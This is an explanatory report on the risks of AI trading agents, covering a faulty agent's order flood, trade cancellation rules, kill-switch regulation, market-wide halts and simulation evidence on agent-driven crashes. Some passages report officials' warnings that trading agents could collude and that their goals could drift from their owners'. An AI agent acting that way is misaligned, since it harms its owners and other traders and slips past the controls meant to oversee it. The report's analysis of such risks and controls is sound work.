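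US exchanges can cancel a trade that is "clearly erroneous", usually because its price was far from the recent market price. A mistaken quantity is not enough if the price was reasonable. After the crash of May 2010, exchanges cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from those shortly before the crash. After Knight's flood, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30%, so Knight had to bear most of its losses.

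Since 2022, US exchanges have generally let trades stand if they were inside the stock's LULD band. In the running case, the price never falls more than 6.25% below its starting level, and the code's orders fill at the prices available at the time. The owner should therefore expect to keep all 3,000 trades.

Canceling more trades would help the agent's owner at other traders' expense. Suppose someone buys 200 shares at $94 during the flood and sells them at $99, for a profit of $1,000. If an exchange cancels only the purchase, that person owes 200 shares and may have to buy them at a higher price. Traders who fear this could refuse to buy during a crash, when buyers are most needed.

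### The legal duty to have a kill switch

In the EU, Article 12 of RTS 6 requires an investment firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue it is connected to. This includes orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients. The European Commission notes in the regulation's preamble that this works only if the firm can trace each order to its source.

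ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) addresses whether a firm needs a single button that cancels every order in every type of asset. It defines the duty by its result, the ability to withdraw any or all outstanding orders at once. A firm with separate systems for shares and futures would need to check that it could stop both in an emergency.

Article 12 covers unexecuted orders, so a firm could comply with it and still fail to stop the agent in the running case, because the firm also needs a way to block new orders. The European Commission comes closer to requiring this in Article 21, under which firms that give clients direct access to a market must have systems that can automatically block or cancel certain orders.

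CQG's *Emergency Controls* describes a kill switch in commercial trading software. The user can cancel waiting orders by account, trader, contract or algorithm, and can limit the cancellation to buy or sell orders. The software then asks for confirmation, which takes a few seconds but could prevent someone from cancelling a healthy program's orders by mistake. An automatic stop for a fast agent should not need confirmation.

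Trading venues have a similar duty under a companion regulation, RTS 7. CME Group's *MTF Venue Kill Functionality Policy* (2019) sets out how a customer, the venue, a clearing house or a regulator can start a cancellation on BrokerTec, an electronic trading venue. This gives a firm a second way to withdraw its orders if its own systems have failed.

Legal duties for trading firms do not guarantee that every business with an AI model can switch it off. Wang and Saxena cite a 2026 Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures. The survey covered AI in banking generally, so it is weak evidence about trading desks.

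### A kill switch for the whole market

In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) raised the possibility of controls that would "limit or stop trading market-wide" if faulty AI models caused a market meltdown. She presented this as a question for the Bank of England's simulation work and did not propose a specific rule. The simulations could also examine whether markets with AI agents are resilient enough, and whether the agents' goals could include public policy objectives.

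Breeden said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She also thought it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a person to oversee every action an agent takes. The Bank was under some political pressure to prepare. Earlier that year, members of Parliament's Treasury Committee had criticised the "wait-and-see approach" of the Bank and the FCA, Computer Weekly reported.

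Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reported that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November that trading agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers. Later that month, the committee examined what could happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

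#### Trapped positions

A market-wide stop could prevent people from selling a stock that really has lost value. Wang and Saxena tested this by lowering the asset's true value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held their shares. With the freeze and limits, the agents could not sell, but the price ended within 0.1% of the new value and the owners were better off than without controls.

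Stopping an agent partway through a trade can increase its owner's risk. Wang and Saxena describe an options trade in which an agent sells one contract, then buys another that caps the possible loss at $400. If a kill switch stopped the agent between the two steps, the owner could lose up to $9,900. A person should therefore be able to complete a protective trade while the agent is blocked.

#### Lost liquidity

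Stopping AI agents also stops any that are buying. Halving the value traders' demand roughly doubled the price falls in the simulated market. If AI agents supplied half the buying in a real market, stopping them all could have a similar effect. A switch that blocked only their sales would let the buyers continue, but it would also disrupt market makers, which need to both buy and sell.

The prospect of a halt can make people sell sooner. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. It closed them twice in the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of the opening, and regulators then suspended it. Many observers blamed the falls on investors rushing to sell before the breaker halted trading, though prices might have fallen sharply anyway.

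#### Knowing which orders to stop

To use a switch for faulty AI models, regulators would need to tell those models' orders from everyone else's, which they may be unable to do, as the previous section explained. Blocking the dedicated connections that brokers offer to agents would stop only some of them. Stopping all automated trading would catch more agents but would also remove conventional market makers. Requiring owners to label their agents' orders would be cheaper, but owners who wanted to keep trading during a halt would have a reason to leave the label off.

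## Judging what a simulated result says about a real market

Someone who tests the running case on a simulated desk might report that the agent can crash a stock. That conclusion combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: the agent's code can loop, a real broker's limits would let the orders through, and the orders would move a real price by several per cent.

| Claim | What a simulated desk can show | What it leaves open |
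|---|---|---|
| The code can loop | Whether a planted fault makes the code repeat its orders | How often that fault occurs in live trading |
| The orders would pass a broker's limits | Which orders a copy of the limits would reject | Whether the copy matches the broker's settings |
| The orders would move the price | How far the price falls under an assumed rule | Whether the rule fits the stock |

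### Looping code and real limits

A simulated desk is a good test of whether code can loop, because the tester can run the same program that will later trade real money. If a lost confirmation makes the program send 3,000 orders to a simulator, it should do the same with a broker, provided the live program has the same version, settings and message formats. Knight's flood came from one server that still ran old code after the other seven had been updated and were working correctly.

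The test can't show how often confirmations go missing, because the tester removes them on purpose. The owner's live logs are a better guide. If 10,000 fills in a row each produced a confirmation, the true rate of loss is probably below 3 in 10,000, if losses are independent of each other. A bug in the next software update would break that assumption, so a clean record is little reason to rule one out.

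To find out whether the orders would get through, a tester has to use the real limits in the simulation. US and EU rules don't give numbers for these limits, so the tester must ask the broker. A wrong guess can change the result completely. For example, at a steady price, raising the account's buying power from $1 million to $10 million lets the flood last more than three minutes instead of about 21 seconds.

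Account limits would stop the running case in many retail accounts, whatever the simulator shows. Robinhood gives an agent a separate account and restricts it to the money deposited there, according to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). If the account also prohibits short sales, the flood ends after ten orders. A bug that bought shares instead would stop when the deposit ran out. A $5,000 deposit would buy 50 shares at $100 each. These limits would not stop 300 agents that each sell their own shares.

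An owner can test some limits in the live account at little risk. For example, the owner can try to sell one more share than the account holds, which should fail. If the sale goes through, the account allows short sales, and the owner can buy the share back for about $100.

### What a fitted price response means

Testing whether the orders would move a real price is much harder, because that depends on how other traders respond. Nandi and colleagues tried to base this part of their simulator on records of every change near the top of the order book for five Nasdaq stocks on 21 June 2012. Each stock had between 148,000 and 669,000 changes.

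For each second, they calculated the imbalance between buy and sell orders at the three best prices on each side. They then measured how far the midpoint, halfway between the best buying and selling prices, moved over the next second. A regression found the line that best fits these pairs:

change in midpoint, in half-spreads = slope × imbalance

The imbalance runs from −1, when only sell orders are waiting, to +1, when only buy orders are. The first section's example for Microsoft uses a slope of 0.479, so an imbalance of −0.5 gives a fall of about a quarter of a half-spread. The half-spread in that section's order book is one cent, so the fall there would be about a quarter of a cent.

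| Stock | Slope after one second | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.016 | −0.005 to 0.037 |
| Apple | 0.018 | −0.003 to 0.039 |
| Amazon | 0.032 | 0.015 to 0.049 |
| Intel | 0.348 | 0.287 to 0.417 |
| Microsoft | 0.479 | 0.406 to 0.574 |

Microsoft's slope is about 27 times Apple's, so a tester who fitted a simulator to Apple might conclude that waiting orders hardly matter, while one who fitted it to Microsoft would conclude that they matter a lot.

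#### Why tick size matters

Much of this difference comes from the tick size, which was one cent for these stocks. Intel and Microsoft traded at about $27 and $30, and the gap between their best buying and selling prices was usually one cent, the minimum, so traders had to queue at the same prices. When the queue of buyers is much shorter than the queue of sellers, it will probably empty first and the price will drop by a cent.

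Google, Apple and Amazon traded at about $220 to $580, with spreads of several cents. A trader who wants to sell sooner can offer a slightly lower price instead of joining a queue, so the length of the queue is less informative. The wide spread also makes the slope look smaller, because the regression measures price changes in half-spreads. Apple's half-spread was about seven cents, compared with half a cent for Microsoft.

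The two slopes are much closer in cents, at 0.13 for Apple and 0.24 for Microsoft, but they differ widely again as a share of the stock's price. Microsoft's 0.24 cents is about 0.008% of $30, and Apple's 0.13 cents is about 0.0002% of $580. All of these units are valid, so a tester has to decide which one the simulator should match the real market in. The running case needs an accurate percentage response because a flash crash is a percentage fall.

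Nandi and colleagues searched for order patterns that benefit from the price response, and their results depended on the choice of unit. When they matched half-spreads, the best pattern gained 2.84 units per session with Microsoft's slope and almost nothing with Apple's. When they matched ticks, the gains were 1.52 and 0.88, respectively. They concluded that the original contrast between the two kinds of stock came from the unit.

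Other choices also change the slopes. Counting only the best price on each side, instead of the best three, roughly halves the slopes for Intel and Microsoft. Looking ten seconds ahead raises those two slopes to about two half-spreads and changes the sign of Apple's. The link may also not be causal, since bad news could both lead traders to place more sell orders and lower the price.

The slopes also describe waiting orders, whereas the market orders in the running case fill at once. A tester therefore can't use 0.479 in place of the $0.0004 a share that Wang and Saxena assume for price impact. They did not fit the $0.0004 to a particular stock, and their comparison with a thinly traded stock is only rough.

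### What the ABIDES check found

A regression on past data cannot show what would have happened if one trader had added an order. Nandi and colleagues tested the effect of adding an order in ABIDES, a separate simulator in which prices move only because other simulated traders react.

The first test measured whether a trader earned more by displaying large orders. Profits varied so much from run to run that the test could have detected an effect only if it were ten to twenty times as large as expected. The second test measured the price itself. Every 60 seconds, a test agent placed waiting orders on one side of the book, recorded the midpoint over the next five seconds and cancelled the orders. The test compared each change in the midpoint with the change at the same moment in an identical market without the orders, across 100 simulated markets.

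The table gives the results after one second, in half-spreads. Order size is relative to the quantity that other traders typically offer at the best prices.

| Size of the waiting orders | Distance from the best price | Measured effect | Prediction from Microsoft's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 1 tick | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 2 times | 1 tick | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 6 times | 1 tick | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 2 times | 5 ticks | 0.01 | 0.13 |

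For small orders near the best price, the price moved about as far as the fitted slope predicted. Making the orders six times as large didn't move the price any further, although the formula predicted a move more than three times as large. Orders placed further from the best price had almost no effect after one second.

The nearby orders may have moved the price mainly by absorbing trades that would otherwise have pushed it the other way, rather than by frightening other traders. Each minute, other traders filled between five and nine lots of the nearby orders, compared with less than one lot of the distant ones.

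A formula that works for ordinary orders can fail for a flood, which is far outside the range of the data behind it. In Wang and Saxena's price rule, ten times the selling always has ten times the immediate effect at a given level of price impact. A tester could check this by selling 50 and then 500 shares a second in ABIDES and comparing the price falls. But ABIDES is also a model, so agreement between the two simulators would be weaker evidence than agreement with real trades.

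A trading firm has better evidence in its own records. It can run its past sales through the simulator and compare the predicted price moves with the actual ones. Few of those sales will have been as fast as a flood, so the firm would still have to extrapolate to the most dangerous cases.

Knight's flood is a rare real example at a comparable speed, about twice the running case's rate in each stock. In Wang and Saxena's market, steady trading at that rate would move a $100 stock by about 12.5%. Only 37 of the 154 stocks Knight traded moved by more than 10% while Knight made up more than half of the trading. The stocks had different prices and trading volumes, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the simulated market is thinner than most of the markets Knight disrupted.

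### How the crash depends on timing, depth and order size

Wang and Saxena changed one assumption at a time to see which ones the simulated crashes depended on. The table shows the share of runs with DeepSeek-based agents in which the fake headline caused a fall of at least 5%.

| Change to the simulation | 200 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% |
| Each agent has its own cycle of 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% |
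| Twice as much demand from value traders | 0% | 100% |
| Half as much demand from value traders | 100% | 100% |
| Half the price impact | 13% | 100% |
| Twice the price impact | 100% | 100% |
| Three times the random price movement | 93% | 100% |
| Agents hold different numbers of shares | 100% | 100% |

The crash persisted under all but one of the changes to the simulation when there were 400 agents, but several changes almost eliminated it when there were 200. The claim that 200 agents can crash a market therefore depends much more on the simulation's settings than the same claim about 400. Most settings had only 30 runs, so the 13% crash rate for agents on their own cycles represents four crashes, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 31%.

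#### Agents on different clocks

In the main experiment, all the agents shared a 240-second cycle, but real agents run different software at different speeds. When Wang and Saxena gave each agent its own cycle, 400 agents caused a crash in 13% of runs, but 600 still caused one in 97%.

A rough calculation explains the difference. Suppose each agent reads the headline at its next decision and its order arrives one cycle later. An agent with a 60-second cycle then sells one to two minutes after the headline, and one with a 600-second cycle sells 10 to 20 minutes after it. With these varied cycle lengths, total selling by the 400 agents peaks at an average of about 144 shares a second, compared with 467 when all the agents have the same cycle length. The lower rate is about that of 120 agents in the main experiment, where the market crashed in 2% of runs with 100 agents and in 30% with 150.

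By the same calculation, 600 agents on their own cycles sell about as fast as 185 agents did in the main experiment. Their selling also lasts longer, which gives several large orders more chances to arrive together.

The gap between real agents' decisions could be even wider than ten minutes. If owners ran their agents once a day, a headline would lead to sales spread over many hours. But agents that start whenever a news alert arrives don't wait for their next scheduled decision, so a thousand of them could react at almost the same time even if their normal schedules were unrelated. A tester who wants to apply these results needs to know what makes each agent start and how long it takes to decide.

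#### Deeper markets

Depth is how much trading a market can absorb without a large change in price. Wang and Saxena made their market two, five and ten times deeper by multiplying the demand from value traders by each number and dividing the price impact by the same number. The table combines their results with the price rule's prediction for the running case.

| Depth | Number of agents that caused a crash in at least 96% of runs | Lowest price in the running case |
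|---|---|---|
| Original market | 300 | $93.75 |
| 2 times deeper | 600 | $96.88 |
| 5 times deeper | 1,500 | $98.75 |
| 10 times deeper | 3,000 | $99.38 |

The number of agents needed to crash the market grows in proportion to its depth, or slightly faster near the threshold. In the original market, 200 agents caused a crash in over 90% of runs. When the depth and the number of agents were both doubled, to 400 agents, or both multiplied by ten, to 2,000, the market crashed in at most 24% of runs. A larger group spreads its orders more evenly over the cycle, so chance clusters of orders add less to the price fall.

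The faulty agent in the running case does not multiply in this way. It sells 500 shares a second in any market. This causes a flash crash in the original market, but a fall of less than 1% in a market ten times deeper. The agent's owner could still lose money in the deeper market, but other traders might hardly notice.

#### Smaller orders

Splitting each agent's sale into four orders prevented headline crashes with 200 agents but not with 400. Splitting it into two was less effective. With 200 agents, the market still crashed in 13% to 17% of runs, compared with 87% to 93% when each agent sold in a single order.

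Splitting also reduces how much the agents deepen a crash they did not start. In the larger price shock with 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell 17.3% with single orders, 13.2% with two orders each and 11.2% with four.

In all 15 settings that Wang and Saxena tried, 400 agents deepened this larger shock by at least 3.5 percentage points. Their effect on the smaller shock, a 2.6% fall, depended more on the market. With value traders' demand doubled, the DeepSeek agents did not turn it into a crash, and the deepest fall averaged 2.2%. Agents can therefore make a severe crash worse under a wide range of assumptions, but they need a thin market to turn a small fall into a crash.

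### What the simulations leave out

Changing a simulation's settings can test only what the model already includes. Wang and Saxena's market has only one stock and no order book. TradeGauntlet has an order book, but fills it with a constant quantity of orders and tests only one account. It leaves out delays, auctions and trading on other exchanges.

| Missing from Wang and Saxena's market | Likely effect on the simulated fall |
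|---|---|
| People and conventional programs that also sell on the news | Too small, with too much of it blamed on AI agents |
| Value traders who run out of money or stop buying | Too small |
| New buyers attracted by a low price | Too large |
| Brokers' limits, when the test leaves them off | Too large |
| Options dealers who sell shares to protect their own positions | Too small |

The most important omission in the headline test is probably that only the AI agents react to news. Without them, the simulated price moves no more after the fake headline than it would at random. In 2000, before language-model agents existed, the fake Emulex press release caused a steep fall in the company's share price. In a real market, faster traders might push the price down before the agents finish their first decision. The agents could then deepen the fall, or sell while other traders were already buying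 the shares back. The simulation does not show which is more likely.

Agents can also affect share prices by trading options. Wang and Saxena report that Robinhood opened options trading to customers' agents in July 2026. A dealer who sells options often trades the underlying shares to limit the risk, and in some cases has to sell more of them as the price falls. If many agents bought the same kind of option, they could therefore cause share sales without trading the shares themselves.

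#### How realism tests work

Researchers can check a simulator by comparing simulated and real markets, usually on patterns that appear in many markets. One is heavy tails, which means very large price changes are more common than they would be under a bell curve. Another is volatility clustering, in which large changes tend to follow other large changes. A third is that the direction of one price change is little help in predicting the direction of the next.

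Nandi and colleagues compared 12-minute sessions of TradeGauntlet with 30 real trading periods of similar length for each of the five Nasdaq stocks. Real one-minute price changes were two to four times as volatile as the simulated ones. They also had heavy tails and clustering, which the simulated changes lacked. The simulator reproduced only one pattern, the lack of any link between one price change and the next.

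The researchers then replaced the simulated price path with real ones and repeated some tests. The order patterns gained about as much from the price response as before. They had never triggered the fixed conduct rules on simulated prices, but on real prices they did so in 16 to 23 of 30 periods, because larger price moves brought the account's waiting orders into contact with its own trades. A tester could also repeat a flood detector's test on real prices, since a detector with no false alarms in a calm simulation may produce many on real prices.

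Wang and Saxena's market would fail one of these tests by design. Its value traders always know that the stock is worth $100 and push the price back towards it. Under the price rule, a calm market without agents stays within about eight cents of $100 for 95% of the time, and a rise in one minute tends to be followed by a fall in the next, with a correlation of about −0.4. Tripling the random movement made little difference to the crashes, so the unrealistic calm may not matter much. The guaranteed return to $100 matters more, because it ensures that there are buyers at every price and determines how much the agents' owners lose by selling.

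A simulator can also pass every test of this kind and still be useless for measuring a flood. A replay of real prices has perfect tails and clustering, but its prices don't respond to the agent's orders. To support a claim about price falls, a simulator also has to match how real markets respond to large trades. According to Breeden, the Bank of England has experience with a different method, a stress exercise run over several rounds to examine how market participants behave as they learn what the others have done. Such an exercise could show how real firms expect to respond to a sudden price fall, including whether they expect to keep buying.

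### How many agents could take part

The most widely quoted measure of exposure is Robinhood's count of accounts for customers' agents. The Information reported that, according to Robinhood, customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July 2026, when the company had 27.7 million customers. That is about one account for every 400 customers. Wang and Saxena, citing a CoinDesk article of 30 September, give more than 150,000 by September, so the number of accounts roughly doubled in about three months.

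The count is weak evidence of how much the agents trade. A Robinhood vice president, Abhishek Fatehpuria, told The Information that some customers seemed to use the accounts mainly for research. Others were comparing an agent's results with their own or running agents against one another. The Information gives no figure for how many agents trade without approval, how many trades they make or how much money they control. Wang and Saxena found that 17 of 26 options-trading systems can trade with no mandatory human step, but owners may still choose to approve each trade.

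Wang and Saxena note that 1,500 agents, enough to crash a simulated market five times as deep as their original one, are about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts. This comparison makes a crash sound easier than it is, because each simulated agent holds $30,000 of the same stock, $45 million in total. If a typical real account held $3,000, the same sale would need about a tenth of Robinhood's agent accounts, or 15,000, with all their money in that stock. A stock that popular would probably have a much deeper market. A small company's shares are easier to move, but fewer agents are likely to own them.

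Accounts at one broker are also only part of the total. CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying* is a commentary by a hydrologist with no trading experience who used Claude Code to build a system that trades around the clock. It cites an estimate that AI agents operate more than 30% of wallets on Polymarket, a market for bets on future events. The agents' share of the money may differ, since one person can open many wallets and leave most of them almost empty. But the commentary shows that a count of brokers' dedicated connections will miss agents that individuals build for themselves.

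Evidence about professional firms is thinner. Breeden's statement that they mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research relies on a review of practitioners' views by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body. Surveys can also mislead, because firms may use "agent" for anything from a chatbot that summarises reports to a program that sends orders. For this reason, Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise scepticism about claims of AI adoption in banking. To estimate the risk of an order flood, a survey would have to ask how many systems can send an order without approval, how many do, and what limits apply to them.

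### What officials and traders expect

Officials worry mainly about future risks. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded in April 2026 that the financial system had not adopted agentic or generative AI "in a manner that would present systemic risk". According to CNA, the committee also said the risks were likely to increase, perhaps rapidly, and asked regulators to do more work on AI agents in markets.

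Jonathan Hall, a member of that committee, has warned that the risk could grow through a "monoculture" in which firms no longer have any financial reason to use a different model, CNA reports. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, has also warned that widespread use of the same models could make markets move together and amplify stress. In the simulations, agents with similar responses did crash a thin market, which supports the mechanism. There is also some sign of concentration, since 12 of the 15 academic trading designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed use models from the GPT-4 family. But academic designs may be a poor guide to what people trade with, and the earlier runs with mixed models suggest that variety offers limited protection.

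Besides her concern about shared models, Breeden said that agents' goals could drift from the ones their owners set, and that regulators now need to ask whether the whole system can observe and contain what the models do. She added that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, reported this for Reuters as a potential shift, after the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were enough.

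The CNA commentary argues that the officials are watching the wrong group, because thousands of individuals can now build agents outside any bank. This is a fair criticism of a judgement based on how financial firms use AI. The commentary is weaker as evidence of danger to the financial system, because its main example is a betting market. A crash there would hurt the people trading in that market but need not spread to banks or share prices.

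Professional traders are more sceptical about the pace of change. They expected to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, according to *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, November 2026). They have an interest in that conclusion, but they also know which tasks their firms are willing to hand over to agents. If they are right, fear of an error like the one in the running case is slowing large firms' adoption of trading agents.

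Retail use would face fewer obstacles than use by firms with direct access to an exchange, because a customer with a few thousand dollars at Robinhood does not need a risk committee's approval and has less to lose from a faulty agent. On the present evidence, a single faulty agent is most dangerous at a firm with a large account and weak limits, whereas a crowd of similar agents is more likely to form among retail customers. The two risks need separate estimates, because the first depends on a few firms' controls and the second on how many customers' agents own the same stock.
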